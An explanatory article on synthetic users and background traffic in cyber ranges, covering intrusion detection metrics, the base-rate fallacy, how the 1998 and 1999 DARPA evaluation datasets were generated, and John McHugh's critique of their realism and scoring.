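# Synthetic users and background traffic in emulated enterprise networks

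## Why does an emulated network need synthetic users?

An emulated network is a test network that imitates an organisation's network by running real operating systems and services, usually on virtual machines. It might contain a mail server, a file server, a directory of accounts and a few dozen office workstations, all of which an attacker can damage without harming anyone. A cyber range is an emulated network that its operators isolate and use for training, testing or exercises in attack and defence. No organisation does its daily work on these machines, so the only activity is what computers do automatically, such as fetching updates or setting their clocks.

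Published definitions of a cyber range include simulated users or traffic. ECSO's *Cyber Range Features Checklist List of European Providers* (2025), from the European Cyber Security Organisation, describes a range as a representation of an organisation's systems "including the simulation of attacks, users and their activities". NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, a one-page description from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists simulated traffic along with replicated web pages, browsers and email.

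Builders use synthetic users to supply this activity. A synthetic user is software that acts on a computer as an employee would, producing network traffic and host logs as side effects. Background traffic is the benign activity in which testers embed their attacks, including both log records and network traffic. A traffic generator is any program that produces background traffic, whether by driving real applications or by writing packets directly. Background traffic makes training exercises more lifelike, but it is indispensable for measuring detection because of what detection software examines and how testers score it.

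### What an intrusion detection system examines

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that examines network traffic or host logs and raises alerts about suspected attacks. A network-based IDS reads packets, the small units in which computers send data, as they pass some point in the network. A host-based IDS reads logs, where the operating system and its applications record logins, program starts and file changes. Packets and logs share only some of the same information. For example, if an intruder logs in with a stolen password over an encrypted connection, the packets may look normal, while the target machine's log shows the account name, the time and every program the intruder then started.

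The sending computer fills in the header at the start of each packet. The header's source address identifies the sender. In the Internet Protocol specification from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), this address is a 32-bit number. A program with enough privileges can write a false one. The time-to-live field (TTL) stops lost packets from circulating forever. According to *Time to Live (TTL)*, a page of the reference site Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia, every router that handles a packet must lower this 8-bit number by at least one and discard the packet when the number reaches zero, so in practice the TTL counts hops. Operating systems commonly start it at 64, 128 or 255, so a packet that arrives with a TTL of 116 probably left a machine that starts at 128 and crossed twelve routers.

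Much web, mail and file traffic travels over TCP, whose current standard is Eddy's *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)* (2022). A computer opens a TCP connection by sending a SYN (synchronise) packet, which the other side acknowledges before any data flow. Every TCP packet also carries a window size, the amount of data that its sender is ready to receive. Operating systems differ in the window size they put into a SYN packet, so an observer can often guess the system from it. These values depend on the machine and the route and have little to do with whether a connection is an attack, so they can cause trouble in test data if the attacks and the background traffic come from different machines.

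*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) compares the two main strategies that detectors use. Signature detection matches activity against known attack patterns, so it finds familiar attacks quickly but tends to miss new ones. Anomaly detection builds a model of what is normal for a user or a computer and flags departures from it. It can in principle catch a new attack or an employee who abuses legitimate access, but a patient attacker may gradually shift the model until it counts illegitimate activity as normal. An anomaly detector also needs normal activity to learn from before it can work.

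Either strategy can produce a false alarm, an alert raised by benign activity. *An Overview of Issues in Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (Mell, Hu and colleagues, 2003) lists several causes. One weak signature searches for a common word such as "help" in the first 100 bytes of a connection. Another fires on all traffic to a high-numbered port because a backdoor program once used that port. Routine traffic from network management tools also causes false alarms. The number of false alarms therefore depends on a site's usual traffic, and Mell and colleagues point out that there is no standard network on which to count them.

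### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and the ROC curve

The detection rate is the share of malicious events that raise an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of benign events that do. Many detectors give each event a score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. An operator who lowers the threshold catches more attacks but also gets more false alarms.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's detection rate on the vertical axis against its false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis, with a point for each threshold. Every curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the detector never raises an alert, to the top right, where it raises one for everything. Random guessing gives the diagonal between those corners, so a useful detector's curve must lie above it, and a good detector's curve rises steeply at the far left. Some products have only one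 practical setting, so they give a single point. Comparing two detectors by detection rate alone is misleading, since either may have reached its rate by tolerating more false alarms.

The percentages on a ROC curve's axes depend on what counts as an event, which could be a packet, a log record or a whole connection. The same hundred false alarms a day gives a very different percentage for each. Mell and colleagues recommend plotting false alarms per unit of time instead, although the result is not strictly a ROC curve.

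### The base-rate calculation

A false-alarm rate that looks tiny on such a plot can still make a detector useless, because benign events far outnumber malicious ones. Axelsson illustrated this with a small site of a couple of dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. If each record counts as one event, 20 events in a million are malicious.

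Suppose that a detector at this site has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It raises an alert on 18 of the 20 malicious events. It also raises one on 0.1% of the other 999,980, which makes about 1,000 false alarms. Of roughly 1,018 alerts, 18 are real, or under 2%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in general form. With I for an intrusive event and A for an alert, the probability that an alert is real is

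P(I | A) = P(I) · P(A | I) / [P(I) · P(A | I) + P(not I) · P(A | not I)]

Here P(I) is 0.00002, P(A | I) is the detection rate and P(A | not I) is the false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate is multiplied by P(not I), which is 0.99998, and that product is much larger than the other term. Even a perfect detection rate would raise the share of alerts that are real only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Lowering the false-alarm rate raises that share a great deal.

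| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | True alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 18 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 18 | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 18 | 15% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 18 | 64% |

Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system, and that in his scenario it must be about 1 in 100,000. Several of the detectors whose published results he examined had rates ten to a thousand times higher.

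How many false alarms people will tolerate is less certain. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. These suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device long before half its alarms were false. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues wrote in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (2000) that more than a few hundred false alarms a day require so much labour that a system becomes too expensive to deploy, however well it detects attacks. Today that labour falls to an organisation's security operations centre (SOC), the staff and tools that review and respond to alerts.

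Axelsson acknowledged that the inputs to this calculation are assumptions, and the result depends a good deal on how many records each intrusion affects. He assumed ten, but allowed that someone using a stolen identity over a long period might affect far more. If each of the two intrusions affected 1,000 records, the detector described above would raise 1,800 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so nearly two thirds of its alerts would be real. The figure of under 2% therefore applies to brief attacks at a site like Axelsson's. Whatever the assumptions, all the false alarms come from benign activity.

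### Measuring on an empty network

The false-alarm rate is undefined on a network without benign activity, because there are no benign events to count. Even a useless detector that raises an alert on every event would catch every attack there without raising a false alarm. Mell and colleagues accept that tests without background traffic are useful because they are cheap and show whether an IDS has a signature for a given attack and labels it correctly. But such tests cannot measure false alarms, and they rely on the assumption that a detector catches the same attacks whether the network is quiet or busy.

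Mell and colleagues think this assumption probably holds at low levels of activity, but it fails at high levels. They report a magazine's test of five commercial products with 27 common attacks. On a quiet network, the products caught roughly 78% to 93% of the attacks. Under the heaviest load, 90 megabits per second, one product caught 15% and the others caught between 63% and 78%. Background traffic thus affects both axes of the ROC curve.

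An intruder's stealth, the degree to which their activity escapes a given detector and defender, also depends on the background activity. An intruder might log in to a file server at ten in the morning with a stolen password. In an office where forty people log in to that server every morning, a rule that raises an alert on each login would produce so many false alerts that the defenders would switch it off. In an empty network, the intruder's login is the only one of the day, so the rule catches it without false alerts. The intruder can then look clumsy simply because there are no other logins to hide among.

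An empty network can also make an intruder seem harder to detect than it would be in a real one. An anomaly detector cannot work without normal activity to learn from, so the intruder may face only signature-based detection and pass unnoticed, even though a model of the real staff's habits would have exposed the same behaviour. Without benign activity, a tester cannot measure a detector's accuracy or an intruder's stealth, or tell whether the test overstates or understates them.

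### Three ways to fill the network

The obvious way to get benign activity is to record traffic on a real network and send it through the test network, a method called trace replay. Hussain, Pradkin and Heidemann describe the steps for recorded attacks in *Replay of Malicious Traffic in Network Testbeds* (2013), and background traffic would need much the same ones. Their capture system by default disguises addresses and removes packet contents to protect privacy. A tool then rewrites the addresses to fit the test network, and Tcpreplay sends the packets with their original timing. The replay keeps the irregular rhythm of real traffic, and they found much less of this variation in a simple artificial stream.

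Replay leaves out the computers at either end. No mail program on a test machine sent the recorded message, and no file server opened the recorded document, so the host logs stay almost empty. Recording and replaying the logs as well is not an easy fix, because host-based detectors draw on many different inputs from a running machine. The recorded packets also don't respond to an attack. In an example from Mell and colleagues, an attacker crashes a web server, but the recorded requests to it continue.

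In packet-level generation, a program composes packets from a specification or a statistical model that sets their rate, sizes and destination ports. The method suits load tests because it can produce any volume on demand. Hussain and colleagues used such a generator to imitate an attack at a constant rate. The headers contain whatever the programmer put there, so the TTL and window size may match no real operating system. The payloads are often filler. The traffic leaves little trace in the host logs, at most some connections that a server accepted or refused.

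Synthetic users create traffic by using applications. The software opens a browser, writes a message in a mail program or saves a document to a shared folder, and the operating system sends the resulting packets with its own headers. If a server goes down, the browser gets an error. The activity also produces log entries for logins, program starts and file changes on the workstation, with matching entries on the servers. Of the three methods, only this one gives a host-based IDS something to examine on every machine.

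The boundaries are not sharp. For benign traffic, Hussain and colleagues ran small agents that fetched pages from real web servers with Curl, a command-line download program. These produce genuine connections and server logs, but the client machine runs one program over and over, whereas an employee's would have a browser, a mail program and a dozen documents open. *LegoTG*, a project of the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI), aimed to combine replay and model-based generation in a single tool, on the ground that what counts as "realistic" depends on how the traffic is used.

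Synthetic users are expensive to build, and an office, a university and an air base each need different ones. They can also introduce simulation artifacts, which are regularities or differences in test data that come from how the data were made and would not appear in a real network. Mell and colleagues warn that an anomaly detector may pick up on artifacts such as window size or typing speed and score well without detecting any real attack.

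Researchers accept the drawbacks of synthetic users largely because real traffic is hard to share. It contains private mail, browsing histories and sometimes passwords. Sanitising a recording may remove content that a detector needs, and nobody can check a large one by hand for leaks. Mell and colleagues expected most organisations to refuse to risk a leak for a research project. One group of testers avoided publishing traffic by copying it live from DePaul University in Chicago onto an isolated network, but other researchers could not repeat that test.

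Real traffic also makes detectors harder to measure because it probably contains attacks that nobody has identified. If a detector flags one, the tester will wrongly count a false alarm. With generated traffic, testers know which events are malicious because they launched the attacks. Lippmann and colleagues chose generated traffic for DARPA's evaluations partly so that they could attack hosts without degrading working Air Force systems and give the recordings to anyone who asked.

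## How were the 1998 and 1999 DARPA datasets made?

In the late 1990s, developers of intrusion detection systems could usually name the attacks their systems should catch, but could rarely say how many false alarms the systems would raise during ordinary office work. Published comparisons were small. Lippmann and colleagues list a 1994 study of two systems and a 1998 study of three. Each study used four types of attack and little background traffic beyond a few automated sessions. In 1999, a magazine compared ten commercial products using more attacks, but did not count false alarms on normal traffic.

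DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) sponsored a larger test that many groups could share, and gave the work to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs for the US Department of Defense. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Intrusion Detection Data Sets* describes the recordings as the first standard data for evaluating intrusion detection systems. The 1998 evaluation covered only systems that DARPA was funding and was mainly meant to improve research. Lincoln's team recorded traffic and logs once and sent copies to every participant, who ran their own detectors on them. Because this test was off-line, the evaluators did not have to learn to configure each system. AFRL ran a smaller companion test in which four systems examined four hours of live traffic.

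### Why the team generated both traffic and attacks

Cunningham, Lippmann and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems without Attacking your Friends* that the team first considered recording a working Air Force network while attacking a few machines on it. They quickly rejected this because no commander would want attacks on a base's network. They next considered removing private details from real traffic and then inserting attacks, but inserting them might have introduced artifacts. Both methods also had the usual drawbacks of real traffic, which are private content and unidentified attacks.

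The team therefore generated everything on a private network. It expected this to protect privacy and prevent artifacts, but later researchers found artifacts in the generated data too.

### The simulated air base

The team first installed a sniffer, a program that records passing packets, at a nearby Air Force base to measure which services people used and how heavily. It then built an isolated network with two halves joined by a router. One half represented the fictional Eyrie Air Force Base and the other represented the internet. In 1998 the simulated base had three target computers, which ran the Unix-type systems SunOS, Solaris and Linux. The team added a Windows NT machine in 1999. Attackers could also target the router.

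A few Linux machines emulated hundreds of other workstations on the base and thousands of hosts outside it. AFRL had modified the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, so that one physical machine could appear on the network under many IP addresses. One gateway computer emulated the base's other workstations. On the internet side, one gateway emulated hundreds of workstations and another emulated thousands of web servers. The kernel handled the low-level details of each connection as usual, so the team did not have to simulate TCP. But the emulated hosts therefore all shared the network software of those few machines.

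In *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, Lippmann, Haines and colleagues (2000) acknowledge that this flat layout with no firewalls did not represent an Air Force base. They had designed a minimal network that could carry the attacks and most of the traffic types they wanted.

### Scripted employees

The team wrote software to do the typical work of each class of employee. Simulated managers read and answered mail, while secretaries wrote and formatted memos. Programmers wrote, compiled and tested code, and system administrators installed software and repaired machines.

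The scripts used an extended version of Expect, a language for controlling programs that normally take input from a person at a keyboard. An Expect script starts a program, waits for a particular prompt and sends a reply. A secretary's script might wait for the login prompt, enter a name and password, open an editor and type a memo. Expect can also imitate human typing by varying the pauses between characters. The team used this feature for telnet, a protocol for typing commands on a remote computer. Telnet is unencrypted, so a sniffer on the network could read whole sessions.

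Some telnet users logged in to work, and the software chose their commands, files, start times and session lengths using probabilities that depended on the user's job. Others only read and answered mail, or queried a database that opened at login. Users mistyped their passwords about as often as people on the real base did. Four programs produced the web traffic, including a text-only browser, a program that imitated several commercial browsers, and a script inside Netscape on the Windows NT machine.

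For the content of these sessions, the team generated some of the mail from word-pair statistics and took other material from public websites and mailing lists. The word-pair method counts how often each word follows another in real messages, then picks each new word based on the one before it. The resulting text has the vocabulary and short phrases of real mail, but its sentences rarely make sense.

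People did the tasks that were too complex to script. Some sent requests to a live system administrator, who answered them and repaired the damage from attacks.

### Matching the traffic to a real base

The team matched the average traffic level in each 15-minute interval to a week of Air Force traffic. Browsing sessions started at random according to a Poisson process, a standard model of independent arrivals, whose rate rose and fell over the day. If the model expects Λ sessions in an interval, the probability of exactly k sessions is

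P(k) = Λ^k · e^(−Λ) / k!

The number of sessions in an interval varies around its expected value Λ with a standard deviation of √Λ, so an interval with 100 expected sessions would usually have between 80 and 120. The model assumes that one user starting to browse has no effect on when anyone else starts. Each session fetched between 1 and 50 pages. The pauses between actions followed an exponential distribution, so short pauses were the most common.

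In 1999, about 411 megabytes of traffic crossed between the base and the simulated internet each day, mostly between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. Even if all of it had crossed in those ten hours, the average rate would have been under 0.1 megabits per second, about a thousandth of the heaviest load in the product test that Mell and colleagues described. Lippmann and colleagues noted that large commercial and academic sites carried far more traffic, but the volume was typical of the base they had measured in 1998, and it kept the files small enough to download.

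The Air Force was using an IDS called ASIM, which searched for suspicious keywords. The team set the frequency of these keywords in telnet sessions, mail and file transfers so that false-alarm rates would resemble those ASIM had produced in operation. This helped in testing other keyword-based detectors, but it did not ensure realistic false-alarm rates for detectors that looked for something else, such as odd packet headers or unusual login times. Lippmann and colleagues warned that their false-alarm rates might not represent those at any working site, and the security researcher John McHugh later objected that the team had not shown the traffic to be realistic.

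### What the recordings contain

| | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Seven weeks, including labelled attacks | Three weeks, with attacks only in week 2 |
| Test data | Two weeks | Two weeks |
| Attack types | 38 | 58 |
| Attack instances | More than 300 in training and test data | 201 in the test weeks |
| Target computers | SunOS, Solaris, Linux | SunOS, Solaris, Linux, Windows NT |
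| Packet recordings | Outside the base | Inside and outside the base |
| Participants | Six research groups | Eight research groups |

Sources differ slightly on these figures. A notice that MIT Lincoln Laboratory supplied with the first 1998 files describes only six weeks of training data, and treats the first two weeks as "alpha" data because the simulation was still stabilizing. For 1999, Lippmann and colleagues count 58 attack types in their text but list 56 in their tables, and the laboratory's dataset page gives "about 56".

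Participants in 1998 received more than 30 CD-ROMs of packet recordings, audit logs from the Solaris machine, periodic lists of running programs and copies of system files. In 1999 the team added a second sniffer inside the base, event logs from the Windows NT machine and nightly file listings from all four target computers. The hundreds of workstations that existed only as addresses produced no logs, so a host-based detector could examine only the targets.

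The 1999 data included two attack-free weeks. This was suggested after the first evaluation, which had given developers of anomaly detectors no clean traffic to learn from. Week 2 of the training data contained some 1998 attacks and a few new ones, mainly to show participants how to report what they found.

### The attacks and the meaning of "stealthy"

*A Database of Computer Attacks for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kendall, 1999) sorts the attacks from the 1998 evaluation into four categories. A probe scans a network for machines and weaknesses, and a denial-of-service attack disrupts a machine or service. In a remote-to-local attack, someone without an account on a machine gains access to it. In a user-to-root attack, someone with an ordinary account gains administrator privileges. The 1999 evaluation added a category for the theft of protected files.

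In 1999 the team launched nearly all network attacks from a dedicated machine, which made it easier to record and label their packets. Custom software changed the routing tables whenever that machine took a new address. Because most attacks came from a different computer than the background traffic did, differences between the computers later helped detectors tell the two apart without recognizing the attack behavior itself.

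Some detectors had missed slow scans in 1998, so the team prepared more attacks that would be hard to notice. The team classed a probe as stealthy if it used no more than ten packets or connections, or waited more than 59 seconds between transmissions. At that pace, checking a thousand ports would take over 16 hours. The stealthy port scans tried only ports with known weaknesses.

The team hid user-to-root attacks differently, because network-based detectors found them by searching telnet sessions for characteristic words. In one attack, the team added the letters "AA" after every character of the attack script, sent the file to the target and removed the extra letters there with a text editor. A background process filled the screen with meaningless text while the script ran. The attacker then made a secret file readable, displayed it, restored its original permissions and deleted the script.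 Other attacks stretched over several sessions or ran after the attacker logged out. The team also used the software that drove its simulated users to hide attack commands among the normal commands of a telnet session.

These methods hide an attack from a sniffer much better than from the logs of the machine under attack. Network-based systems detected far fewer of the stealthy user-to-root attacks than of the plain ones. Systems that read the Solaris audit logs still detected such attacks accurately, although only six stealthy attacks on that machine were included in the comparison. In the 1999 data, calling a user-to-root attack "stealthy" therefore means only that the team designed it to evade the network-based detectors of 1998. A defender who also reads host logs might still detect it.

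### Scoring and results

In 1998, participants had to say which connections and packets belonged to attacks. The team had labelled all of them, with a lot of correction by hand. With no more than ten false alarms a day, the best systems detected over 60% of probes and user-to-root attacks, whether old or new. Systems detected roughly 80% of old denial-of-service and remote-to-local attacks but under 25% of new ones, even when they raised many false alarms.

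The 1999 rules were simpler. Each alert gave a time, a target address and a confidence score. An alert counted as a detection if it had the right target and fell within the attack's duration, usually with 60 seconds' leeway on either side. The evaluators scored each system only on attacks it was designed to detect, and they ignored false alarms during other attacks. They reported each system's highest detection rate with no more than ten false alarms a day.

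Eight research groups entered 18 systems. The best system in each attack category detected, on average, 72% of old attacks without stealth and 19% of new attacks. No system detected any instance of ten of the attack types. Host logs again made a large difference. Three systems caught all 11 user-to-root attacks on Solaris, while no system caught more than 40% of those on Windows NT.

Lippmann and colleagues also give totals for four high-performing systems. Two rule-based systems that combined network and host data detected 85 of 169 attacks (50%) and 81 of 173 (47%). A data-mining system that used only network traffic detected 41 of 102 (40%). A system that searched the Solaris file system for traces of intrusion detected 15 of 27 (56%). Each total covers only the attacks that the system was designed to detect, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the systems. The totals come from each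 system's most sensitive setting, but almost all systems in the evaluation reached their best detection rate within the limit of ten false alarms a day.

Lippmann and colleagues attributed the low false-alarm rates to the small volume of traffic, its fairly constant mix and the three weeks participants had for tuning. Attacks were unusually frequent, at about 20 per weekday of testing, which raised the share of alerts that were real. If each attack counts as one alert, a system that detects 85 attacks in ten days and raises ten false alarms a day has about 46% real alerts. With the same detection and false-alarm rates but two attacks a day, as in Axelsson's example, only about 9% of its alerts would be real.

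The missed attacks are stronger evidence. Some systems did not examine the protocol that an attack used, and others had no rule for the attack or had a threshold that a slow scan never reached. Lippmann and colleagues argued that such failures depend on the attack's traces and the detector's design, so they are relatively independent of the test bed. A detector that ignores a protocol will miss attacks that use it, whatever the network. This argument does not apply to the successful detections, because a detector might have caught an attack by responding to an artifact. The overall percentages also depend on which attacks the evaluators chose.

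### How other researchers used the data

By the time Lippmann and colleagues reported the 1999 results, more than 90 sites had downloaded some or all of the 1998 data and used it to develop research and commercial detectors and to train security analysts. Lincoln Laboratory later built LARIAT, a tool that automated generating traffic and attacks. The laboratory also published another dataset in 2000, which traced an intrusion that led to a denial-of-service attack.

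The most widely used derived dataset came from KDD Cup 1999, a contest at a data mining conference. According to the UCI KDD Archive, which hosts the data, contestants had to build a program that could tell attacks from normal connections. Salvatore Stolfo and colleagues had processed the 1998 packet recordings into records that each summarise one connection. Each record has a label and 41 features, such as the connection's duration and the service it used. *KDD Cup 1999*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, reports about five million training records and two million test records. *Combinatorial Optimization based Feature Selection Method* (2019) reports 24 attack variants in the training set and another 14 that appear only in the test set.

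The new format made the data much easier to use because researchers could apply a general classification method directly to a table instead of first reconstructing connections from gigabytes of packets. Twenty-four participants entered the contest. Lippmann and colleagues described the task as constrained and the participants' performance as high.

According to Fraunhofer FKIE, the table also contained many duplicate records, which biased classifiers towards the most frequent kinds of connection. A later version called NSL-KDD removed the duplicates but could not fix problems in the original traffic, because the remaining records still described sessions that Lincoln's scripts had generated in 1998. Another version, GureKDDcup, added the contents of packets. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) notes other criticisms of the DARPA family, including artifacts, attacks that lack real-world stealth,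 and mismatches between the KDD features and the original recordings.

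## Was the DARPA background traffic ever shown to be realistic?

MIT Lincoln Laboratory matched its generated traffic to an Air Force base's in volume, daily rhythm and mix of services, and called the result realistic. The network researcher Vern Paxson writes in *Homework #6*, an assignment for students at Berkeley, that the study's flaws were not at all clear at the time and that the vast majority of researchers saw no particular shortcomings in it.

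The main dissent came from John McHugh of the CERT Coordination Center, a computer security group at Carnegie Mellon University. His *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) concentrated on the 1998 network recordings and relied on published documents as far as he could. He argued that people would use the data long after its makers had moved on, so the public record had to explain how and why it was made. So when he reports that the evaluators did not validate something, he means that they published no validation. They may have made checks that they never wrote up.

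### The burden of proof

McHugh treated intrusion detection as the problem of separating attacks (the signal) from benign activity (the noise). False alarms come only from the benign activity. Even if every attack in a test were a perfect copy of a real one, the false-alarm rate would be of no use to a buyer unless the background traffic set off detectors about as often as real traffic does. He concluded that the evaluators had to show that the detectors' false-alarm behaviour did not differ significantly between synthetic and real data.

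McHugh found no analysis or experiment that compared false alarms on the DARPA background traffic with false alarms on real traffic. As far as he could tell, the published measures of similarity covered the content of mail and how often users ran various Unix programs. Such similarities cannot replace a comparison of false alarms. Generated mail may have the same word pairs as real mail, for example, but that is irrelevant to a detector that looks for oddly fragmented packets.

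McHugh accepted that researchers often work in contrived settings, usually to control for factors that would confuse the results. But they must then show that the setting did not affect the outcome, often with a small pilot study, and McHugh found no record of one. He asked whether all this mattered and answered, "Perhaps and perhaps not."

This objection leaves the false-alarm rates without support, and McHugh concluded that they deserved little weight until someone validated the background data. The objection does not show that the rates were wrong or, if they were, whether they were too high or too low.

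The laboratory could have validated the traffic without releasing private data by running a few detectors on traffic inside an Air Force base and publishing only the false-alarm counts. Lippmann and colleagues themselves wrote that measurements on restricted data were necessary to determine operational false-alarm rates. The work would still have been laborious, because someone would have had to check whether each alert was a real attack. McHugh thought many of the deficiencies might not have occurred if the evaluators had had the money for data validation and pilot studies.

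Lippmann and colleagues argued that the false-alarm rates could be used to compare detectors on the same reference traffic, even if they did not represent the rates at working sites. McHugh had reason to doubt even this, and quoted Stephen Moshier, an early researcher in wordspotting (the automatic detection of chosen words in recorded speech). Moshier had found that comparisons between techniques were generally invalid because changing the set of test recordings changed the outcome. The results became stable only after his group greatly enlarged its database.

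The same could easily happen with intrusion detectors. One detector might raise false alarms on malformed packets and another on suspicious words in mail. If the test traffic has realistic mail but hardly any malformed packets, the packet-based detector will score better, but the ranking might reverse on a real network. However, McHugh's evidence for this effect came from speech research, and he did not demonstrate it with the DARPA data.

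### What McHugh could measure or count

McHugh made a quick check of the traffic volume. He took four days of the 1998 training data, two with small files and two with large ones, and divided each day's uncompressed file size by its 22 hours of recording. He obtained figures from Portland State University for comparison.

| Traffic | Average rate (kilobits per second) |
|---|---|
| DARPA 1998, Tuesday of week 3 | 8.8 |
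| DARPA 1998, Wednesday of week 5 | 9.9 |
| DARPA 1998, Tuesday of week 5 | 34.0 |
| DARPA 1998, Tuesday of week 4 | 51.4 |
| Portland State, one building with about 100 workstations | about 500 |
| Portland State engineering school, about 1,000 workstations and servers | about 10,000 |

Even the busiest of the four days had about a tenth of the traffic of one university building, although the simulated base supposedly had hundreds of workstations. This shows that the traffic was light, but a university department is a poor check on whether it resembled the traffic of an Air Force base. Lippmann and colleagues maintained that their 1999 volume, roughly 40 kilobits per second over a 22-hour day, was representative of Air Force data from 1998.

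The low rate matters in either case, because more traffic of the same kind should produce proportionally more false alarms. McHugh estimated that at megabit rates the evaluated systems might raise ten to a hundred times as many false alarms per day. A detector at the evaluation's limit of ten a day would then raise 100 to 1,000. Lippmann and colleagues considered more than a few hundred a day too expensive to handle.

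He next discussed "crud", network researchers' term for odd-looking packets sent by faulty but innocent software. Paxson and Steven Bellovin had observed a good deal of it on real networks. It includes storms of packets that close or reset connections, fragments of packets whose headers forbid fragmentation, and retransmitted data that differ from the original. Badly written network software on PCs could also cause packet floods that looked just like a deliberate attack. A detector should flag much of this traffic as suspicious, so it is a natural source of false alarms.

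McHugh found no sign in the published descriptions that Lincoln had considered such packets when generating its background traffic. He did not search the recordings for them. His evidence showed that real networks contained crud, but he only inferred from the descriptions that the DARPA data lacked it. If he was right, detectors that check the structure of packets would have had unrealistically few false alarms. Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan later tested the realism of the data directly by comparing it with real traffic.

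McHugh could count the attacks more exactly because Kendall's thesis lists them. In the 1998 test phase, 45 attacks targeted the Solaris machine, 28 the main Linux machine, 12 the SunOS machine, 10 an additional Linux machine and 5 the router. The base's other simulated computers received only probes. By the end of the training period, participants could have noticed this and configured their detectors to ignore those other computers. That would have cut false alarms and, by reducing the noise, might also have raised the detection rate. McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing so, and nobody knows how much concentrating the attacks on a few machines affected the scores.

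Kendall noted that the network's flat layout prevented the team from directly running "smurf", an attack that tricks many machines on a network into flooding a victim with replies. McHugh suspected that the network's small size favoured detectors that keep a record of every open connection, since they were less likely to run out of memory, and he suggested investigating this.

The mix of attacks was plainly artificial. The training and test data together contained 114 user-to-root attacks, 34 remote-to-local attacks, 99 denial-of-service attacks and 64 probes, whereas probes were by far the most common attacks on real networks. This mismatch distorts any detection rate that combines the categories. For example, a detector that catches 90% of probes and 40% of everything else would catch about 50% of all attacks in the evaluation's mix, but 85% if nine attacks in ten were probes.

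According to McHugh, Lincoln's staff played down the overall detection rate in discussion, but the DARPA sponsor clearly wanted a single number for comparing systems. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* (Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, 2000) does give an overall rate. The best system detected roughly 75% of the 120 test attacks with fewer than two false alarms a day. The paper also gives results for each attack category, which do not depend on the balance between categories.

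### A percentage of what?

DARPA set a goal of a 0.1% false-alarm rate for the systems it funded. McHugh pointed out that the goal was meaningless until someone specified "0.1% of what". Researchers in other fields call this the unit-of-analysis problem.

He answered that the unit must be whatever a detector examines before deciding whether to raise an alert. A simple detector that compares each packet with a list of patterns makes one decision per packet, while one that follows an entire exchange between two computers makes one per session. The false-alarm rate is then the number of false alarms divided by the number of decisions the detector made on attack-free data. Evaluators cannot use the same denominator for every system because it depends on how each system works.

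In 1998, Lincoln Laboratory used sessions as the unit of analysis for every detector. The test data had roughly 66,000 normal sessions per day, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 66 false alarms a day. If a packet-matching detector examined 50 packets in each session, the same rate per packet would produce 3,300 false alarms a day. Both detectors would meet DARPA's goal, but only the one with 66 false alarms a day would be usable.

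Scoring by session may also have penalised detectors that look for attacks spread over several sessions. Such a detector may recognise an attack only in the last session, and McHugh read the rules as not allowing it to go back and relabel the earlier ones. If it flagged those sessions early, on weak evidence, it risked extra false alarms.

Lincoln's published ROC curves plotted false alarms per day instead of percentages. McHugh called the result a "pseudo-ROC" because it mixes a property of the detector with a property of the traffic. Changing the timestamps so that a day's recording spanned twelve hours would double the false alarms per day, even though the detector would make the same decisions. He traced the practice to wordspotting research in the 1970s. Moshier told him that a military customer had wanted to know how many alarms a person could handle, so the measure modelled the user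 rather than the incoming signal.

Mell and colleagues later recommended this measure, but their position conflicts with McHugh's less than it appears to. McHugh agreed that reporting how many alerts an analyst would face each day was legitimate. He wanted the graphs to state the traffic rate as well, so that readers could estimate the workload at their own sites. He also preferred to measure workload by counting all alerts, since true ones take time too.

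McHugh also objected to how Lincoln obtained its curves. Many detectors output only yes or no, so in 1999 Lincoln asked participants to report degrees of confidence. In one discussion, someone suggested that a detector that recognises an attack in four steps should report 25% confidence after the first step, 50% after the second, and so on. He considered this clearly wrong. Matching half the steps does not make an attack 50% likely. The likelihood depends on how often benign sessions match the same steps, which nobody can estimate without realistic background traffic.

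These objections to the scoring need no further evidence because anyone can check the reasoning. It is unknown how much addressing them would have changed the ranking of the 1998 systems.

### When ordinary traffic counts as a stealthy attack

Kendall's four categories, which he took from earlier work by Daniel Weber, group attacks by the attacker's goal. McHugh thought this unhelpful for studying detection, because attacks with the same goal can leave entirely different traces. One denial-of-service attack crashes a machine with a malformed packet, while another sends a user thousands of mail messages. A developer can therefore learn little about what the detector missed from a single score for all denial-of-service attacks.

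McHugh suggested grouping attacks by the part of the network software they exploit. Three of the denial-of-service attacks, called Land, Teardrop and Ping of Death, do their damage while the victim's machine is processing the packets, before any application sees them. An outside observer can detect all three by checking how the packets are built. McHugh admitted that he was speculating about the benefits of a different taxonomy. He could not check them by rescoring the evaluation, because Lincoln's public reports did not give results for individual systems.

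A more serious problem with the taxonomy is that it defines an attack by the attacker's intent, which a detector cannot observe. McHugh warned that, in the name of stealth, "patterns that appear naturally in background traffic can be inserted and labeled attacks". Probes are the clearest case, because computers often contact one another to check whether a service is available. A few packets that check for a mail server may come from an intruder or from another organisation's mail system.

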